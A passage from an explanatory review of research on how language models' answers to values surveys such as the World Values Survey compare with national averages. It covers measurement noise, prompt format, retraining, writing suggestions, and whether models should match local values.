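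Daryani and colleagues were mainly interested in time, so for the 36 countries whose values had measurably moved, they checked which past survey each model's placement matched best. The best match was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest survey. For Claude, the latest survey was the best match for only 36 percent of countries, barely more than chance when each country has three or four surveys. For Gemini and Qwen, it was the best match for about 57 percent.

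The real lag is probably shorter than these averages. A model can only match the latest survey or an older one, so any random error in its placement adds to the measured lag.

Telling the models which year to answer for made almost no difference to how well they matched the latest survey. When Daryani and colleagues also asked about earlier years, the models' answers mostly shifted in the right direction but not far enough. Ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, had moved steadily in one direction, and the models' answers typically shifted 45 to 68 percent as far. The answers also shifted for four countries that had hardly changed.

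Six other countries, including Japan and India, had changed direction, and the models mostly failed to reproduce this. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and country showed a sharp turn at the right time and of at least half the right size. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe turned at the right time but covered only 19 percent of the distance.

### Retraining

Retraining could in principle fix what a prompt can't, since it changes the model itself. So far the results are mixed. Wedgwood and colleagues included three small models, each built for one language (Arabic, Hindi or Russian), and none predicted answers in its own region better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. The Arabic model's predictions were further from Arab opinion than the default answers were. Size could be the reason, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini are much larger.

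Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, retrained Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, on the survey answers of the five groups it had matched worst. All five groups were American, and one was men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The training took 14 minutes and left out every question about religion. They then asked the model how important God is, to see whether it had learned something general about these groups.

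The training reduced the model's error by 17 percent for the five American groups and by 10 percent for people in Slovakia, who are about as religious. But the error for Chinese people rose by about 50 percent, because the training had raised the model's answers for everyone, including people in China, where half of the respondents give God the lowest possible score. When the researchers retrained a smaller Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, on Chinese groups, its error for those groups rose by 14 percent. These results all come from one survey question, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

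The damage to other countries may not matter for a national model, since a Swedish model only has to be good at Sweden, but it matters a lot for a model that serves everyone. Training on many countries at once doesn't obviously solve the problem. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on survey answers from 14 countries. Every model then matched individual respondents better, by up to 12 points out of 100, but its answers for people from different countries became much more alike. On a scale where the real respondents' differences score 38, the models scored 18 to 31 before training and less than 11 afterwards. They had mostly learned to give the most common answer, whichever country the prompt named.

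## Can survey answers show a model's values, and should they match a national average?

Tao and colleagues acknowledged that they asked everything in English and that their ten near-synonyms for "average human being" cover few of the ways to word a prompt. They also warned against assuming that a model's survey answers predict what it does in ordinary use. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with real behaviour, which is some evidence of such a link in humans. But a language model may arrive at its answers in a very different way, so that evidence doesn't carry over.

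### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind studies of this kind: that a model's cultural leanings stay the same when the test format changes, that closeness to a culture on a few issues predicts closeness on the rest, and that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and concluded that none of the assumptions holds in general.

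The format test used 180 survey questions with four-point answer scales and data from 15 countries. One change reversed the order of the options, and another asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither affects what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

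The comparison slightly exaggerates how much the models' answers vary. A country's average can fall anywhere on the scale, but a model has to pick one of four options, each 0.33 from the next. A model that switches between two neighbouring options will therefore seem to vary a lot compared with the small differences between countries. Still, a model with firm views on religion shouldn't change its answer because "very important" moved from the top of the list to the bottom.

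Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences without asking about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs into 600 contrasting pairs, 100 for each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, one letter in a pair might sound individualist and the other collectivist. They then asked the five models to rate the letters, varying how they asked.

| What changed | Dimensions with a significant change (of 6) | Largest significant effect |
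|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters, or rating each alone | 3 | 0.17 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 5 | 0.09 |
| Role: hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 | 0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or no reasons | 3 | 0.77 |

Of the 24 combinations, 14 made a statistically significant difference. The rows are only roughly comparable because the effects come from two different formulas. Attitudes to hierarchy were the most stable. Only the number of points on the scale made a significant difference to them, and that difference was small.

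Some of these changes are not trivial. The prompt placed the hiring manager in "an organization focused on improvement and progress", a hint the other two roles lacked, and the choice of role had the most effect on long-term versus short-term orientation. Asking people for reasons can change their judgements too. No human recruiters took the same test, so it's unclear whether the models were less consistent than people would have been.

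To test the second assumption, the researchers had models answer Hofstede's 24 questions as typical people from 65 countries, 13 per model. They grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then using every smaller combination. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance. When most dimensions were included, agreement rose above 0.8 (1 is a perfect match), but by then the two groupings used nearly the same data. Real people's answers showed the same pattern, so it comes mostly from Hofstede's dimensions rather than a fault in the models. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a model close to Finland on ten questions would also be close on an eleventh.

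The models did worst on the steering test. When they answered the 180 questions as people from the 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' averages as those averages were from each other. Tuning the prompts with DSPy, which Eren and colleagues also used, cut the ratio to 1.94.

The 6.14 is hard to believe. Even if two countries typically differ by only 0.114 on a question, it would put the models about 0.7 away on a scale of length 1, so they would be giving nearly the opposite answer most of the time. The 1.94 is more plausible, at roughly one step or less on the four-point scale. The 1.94 also doesn't contradict the gains from cultural prompting, because Khan and colleagues measured how close the prompted answers came to people's, not whether they were closer than the default answers.

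### The neutral option

Offering a neutral option can change a model's answers a lot. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, using questions that forced a choice. Khan and colleagues got a similar result with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries.

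Dang and colleagues think direct questions often produce cautious replies that hide a model's leanings, so GPT-4o could have such a preference despite its neutral answers. In their test of direct questions, 40 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model were a 5 or 6 out of 10, and a small Llama model refused up to 30 percent of the questions. They also made the models choose between two actions, such as supporting or opposing a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. All three models they tested scored as more secular and further toward self-expression on these dilemmas than on the direct questions.

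To test whether the dilemmas measured the right thing, 65 Vietnamese people answered both the direct questions and the dilemmas. Their direct answers significantly predicted their choices for six of the ten topics, which is a decent result, but the two formats may measure different things for the other four. Neither format is obviously the correct measure. A chatbot that can say "it depends" is more like the survey with a midpoint, while an autocomplete tool that has to suggest some next word is closer to the forced choice.

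### Noise in the map positions

In May and July 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad reran the 2024 protocol on twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open-weight ones. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell on its self-expression side, whether their developers were American, European or Chinese.

The individual positions held up less well. For each model and question, they calculated

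noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. They got the first from ten runs of the same prompt and the second from 30 prompts, which were the ten wordings of 2024 in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The last is the spread of the twelve models' average answers. For GPT-4o on the question about the country's aims, this gives (0.42 + 1.14) / 0.67, or about 2.3. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. That happened in 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question, and GPT-4o was above 1 on six of its ten questions.

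The formula makes it too easy to fail. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which would lower GPT-4o's 2.3 to 1.8. Tao and colleagues also averaged over ten wordings, which cancels some of the noise in single answers.

More importantly, the ratio compares models with each other, not with countries. If all twelve models gave typically Swedish answers that varied slightly with the wording, the spread between models would be tiny and the ratio high, but we could still be confident that the models were closer to Sweden than to Jordan. The ratio can also understate instability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, but scored only 0.57 because the models disagree so much on that question.

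The ten wordings used in 2024 differ only in synonyms and share a neutral tone, so averaging over them doesn't account for the effect of tone. Switching to "Be direct and give your candid response" or to a friendlier equivalent moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, both tones moved the models further toward secular and self-expression values.

These units differ from those in the 2024 study because Nguyen and Ahmad fitted their map to the averages of 88 countries instead of to individual people. Country averages vary less than people do, so the same answer counts as more extreme and a model tends to land farther out. Nguyen and Ahmad report that GPT-4o's new position is close to a 2024 "reference" of (3.35, 0.50), but they describe this reference once as the average of the GPT models and once as GPT-4o's own position. Matching coordinates wouldn't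 mean much anyway, because the two maps were built differently. Their study did replicate the direction of the lean.

Refusals are a separate problem. Llama 3.1-8B did not rate abortion or homosexuality under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, did not answer the question about national pride. Countries' positions on the map depend heavily on these questions, and Nguyen and Ahmad point out that safety training is most likely to make a model avoid them. Nguyen and Ahmad also treat AceGPT's case as evidence against the idea that training text causes the Western lean. But AceGPT has no position on the map, so its case doesn't support or weaken that idea.

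### One answer against an average

Part of the trouble comes from comparing a model's single answers with a country's average. Suppose 60 percent of people in country A and 70 percent in country B say yes to a question. A model that perfectly imitates the majority in country A says yes, which counts as 100 percent. That is 40 points from country A and 30 from country B, so the model looks more like country B.

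In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether it is ever justified for a man to beat his wife. It answered "never justified". The closest country was New Zealand, where 91 percent of people gave that answer, and the farthest was Tajikistan, where 23 percent did. A model that always gives the same answer will be closest to the country where the largest share of people agree with it, and its answer can easily be more extreme than any country's average.

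An ordinary Finn also gives one answer per question, and probably sits about as far from the Finnish average as GPT-4o did after cultural prompting. This makes the size of a cultural distance hard to interpret, especially for models that give extreme answers. Extreme answers can't explain the direction, though, because they could just as well have put the models beyond Jordan, and all the models were in the opposite direction. Asking for predicted percentages, as Daryani and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem.

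The map's two axes capture more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on these questions but only 39 percent of the variation between individuals. A model's ten answers are more like one person's than a country's, so the map may leave out more than half of the information in them.

### Evidence from real use

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, more directly tested the worry about writing. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A little over half of the participants got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o while typing.

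The suggestions tended to be Western. The first food suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most of the writers ignored these suggestions. Five of the 36 Indians who received suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with three of the 24 who didn't, which is nearly the same share.

The suggestions had more effect on how people wrote. A simple classifier could tell Indian texts from American ones 91 percent of the time when people wrote without suggestions, and 84 percent of the time when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy dropped from 83 to 60 percent, only slightly above the 55 percent it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". Indians writing about biryani without suggestions mentioned things like raita, lemon pickle and the Malabar recipe, while those with suggestions were more likely to write about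 its "rich flavors and spices".

Some of this is just AI making everyone's writing more alike, since texts also became more similar within each country. But the suggestions moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing more than the reverse (standardised effects of 0.22 and 0.12, both small). Indians also took more of their text from the model (about 53 percent, against 42 percent for Americans), which could account for part of the difference. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

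None of these tasks measured the values on the map, and a person can adopt a phrase like "rich flavors and spices" without becoming any less religious. The experiment supports the concern that people take on a model's habits without noticing. It also shows a practical limit of cultural prompting, because email programs with built-in suggestions often give users nowhere to type a prompt. GPT-4o did adapt, though, when the text already written gave it some Indian context. In Jeripity Venkata's advice experiment, the models' advice was more individualist than local survey answers, which comes closer to showing that models favor certain values outside surveys.

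A mismatch may also make a model less useful. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compared ChatGPT with ErnieBot, a chatbot from China, and found that each largely reflected the norms and ways of thinking of its home culture. This differs from the tests in which Chinese models leaned Western, perhaps because the models and questionnaires were different. They also found that when people solved creative problems with a chatbot from their own culture, the solutions to local problems were more useful but no more original. For global problems, the match made no difference. A field study with ratings from supervisors and their employees gave similar results.

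### Should a model match its users' country?

The main argument for matching is that a model's defaults are never neutral. If nobody adjusts them, people in Jordan get a tool whose answers resemble those of people in Finland, without having had any say in it. A handful of companies would in effect be choosing the values for everyone. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the effect could also reinforce itself, because text that people write with today's suggestions will end up in the training data of later models. Together with the gain in usefulness that Tan and colleagues found for local tasks, these points make a good case that a model used in Jordan should answer with knowledge of, and respect for, how Jordanians see things.

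But a Jordanian user may not share the average Jordanian's values. A model that matches a national average gives a gay teenager or a member of a religious minority the majority's view of how they should live. It can do this even in a country that is split almost evenly, where no single answer represents people well. Agarwal and colleagues, who want models to respect more cultures, admit that treating India or Africa as one culture may itself help erase the smaller cultures inside it.

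The other objection is that matching a national average can conflict with human rights. If a model in Tajikistan had to match the survey, it couldn't tell a user that beating one's wife is never justified, since most people there didn't give that answer. Zhou and colleagues tested whether less Western models do worse on human rights. Five models answered the World Values Survey, and three language models judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The first column of numbers shows how strongly a model's answers favoured Western countries (0 would mean no preference), and the others show the percentage of answers the judges called violations.

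| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more cultural variety brings a higher risk of discriminatory answers, but their numbers barely support this. GPT-3.5 leaned Western twice as strongly as Qwen, yet their rates of such answers under the Universal Declaration differ by only 0.1 points, and GPT-3.5 did worst under the Southeast Asian declaration. The comparison also covers only five models, so GPT-4's low rate could simply mean that it was the best trained.

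Some of the answers the judges flagged as violations aren't violations either. GPT-4 and BLOOM were flagged for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in their country's elections, which is a factual claim and doesn't express approval. Other answers can fairly be called violations, such as Llama-3 and BLOOM agreeing that a man who can't father children "is not a real man".

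The objection doesn't depend on these numbers, because it applies if most people in even one country hold a view that a model shouldn't endorse, and the survey includes several such countries. A supporter of matching could answer that models should respect a minimum set of human rights and follow local values on everything else. The regional charters make this easier to defend, because they share the Universal Declaration's core commitments to dignity and equality and didn't come only from the West. But someone has to decide what the minimum includes. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and disagreed on 12 percent, including whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a matter of taste.

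The right target also depends on what the model is used for. Someone who asks what Jordanians think about divorce needs an accurate prediction, so the model should match the national figures, including minority views. Someone who wants help with an email needs it to sound like them, and their earlier emails are a much better guide than their nationality. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that writing tools ask for samples of a user's work. Advice is the hardest case, because someone who asks whether to accept an arranged marriage may be asking because they're unsure about the local view.
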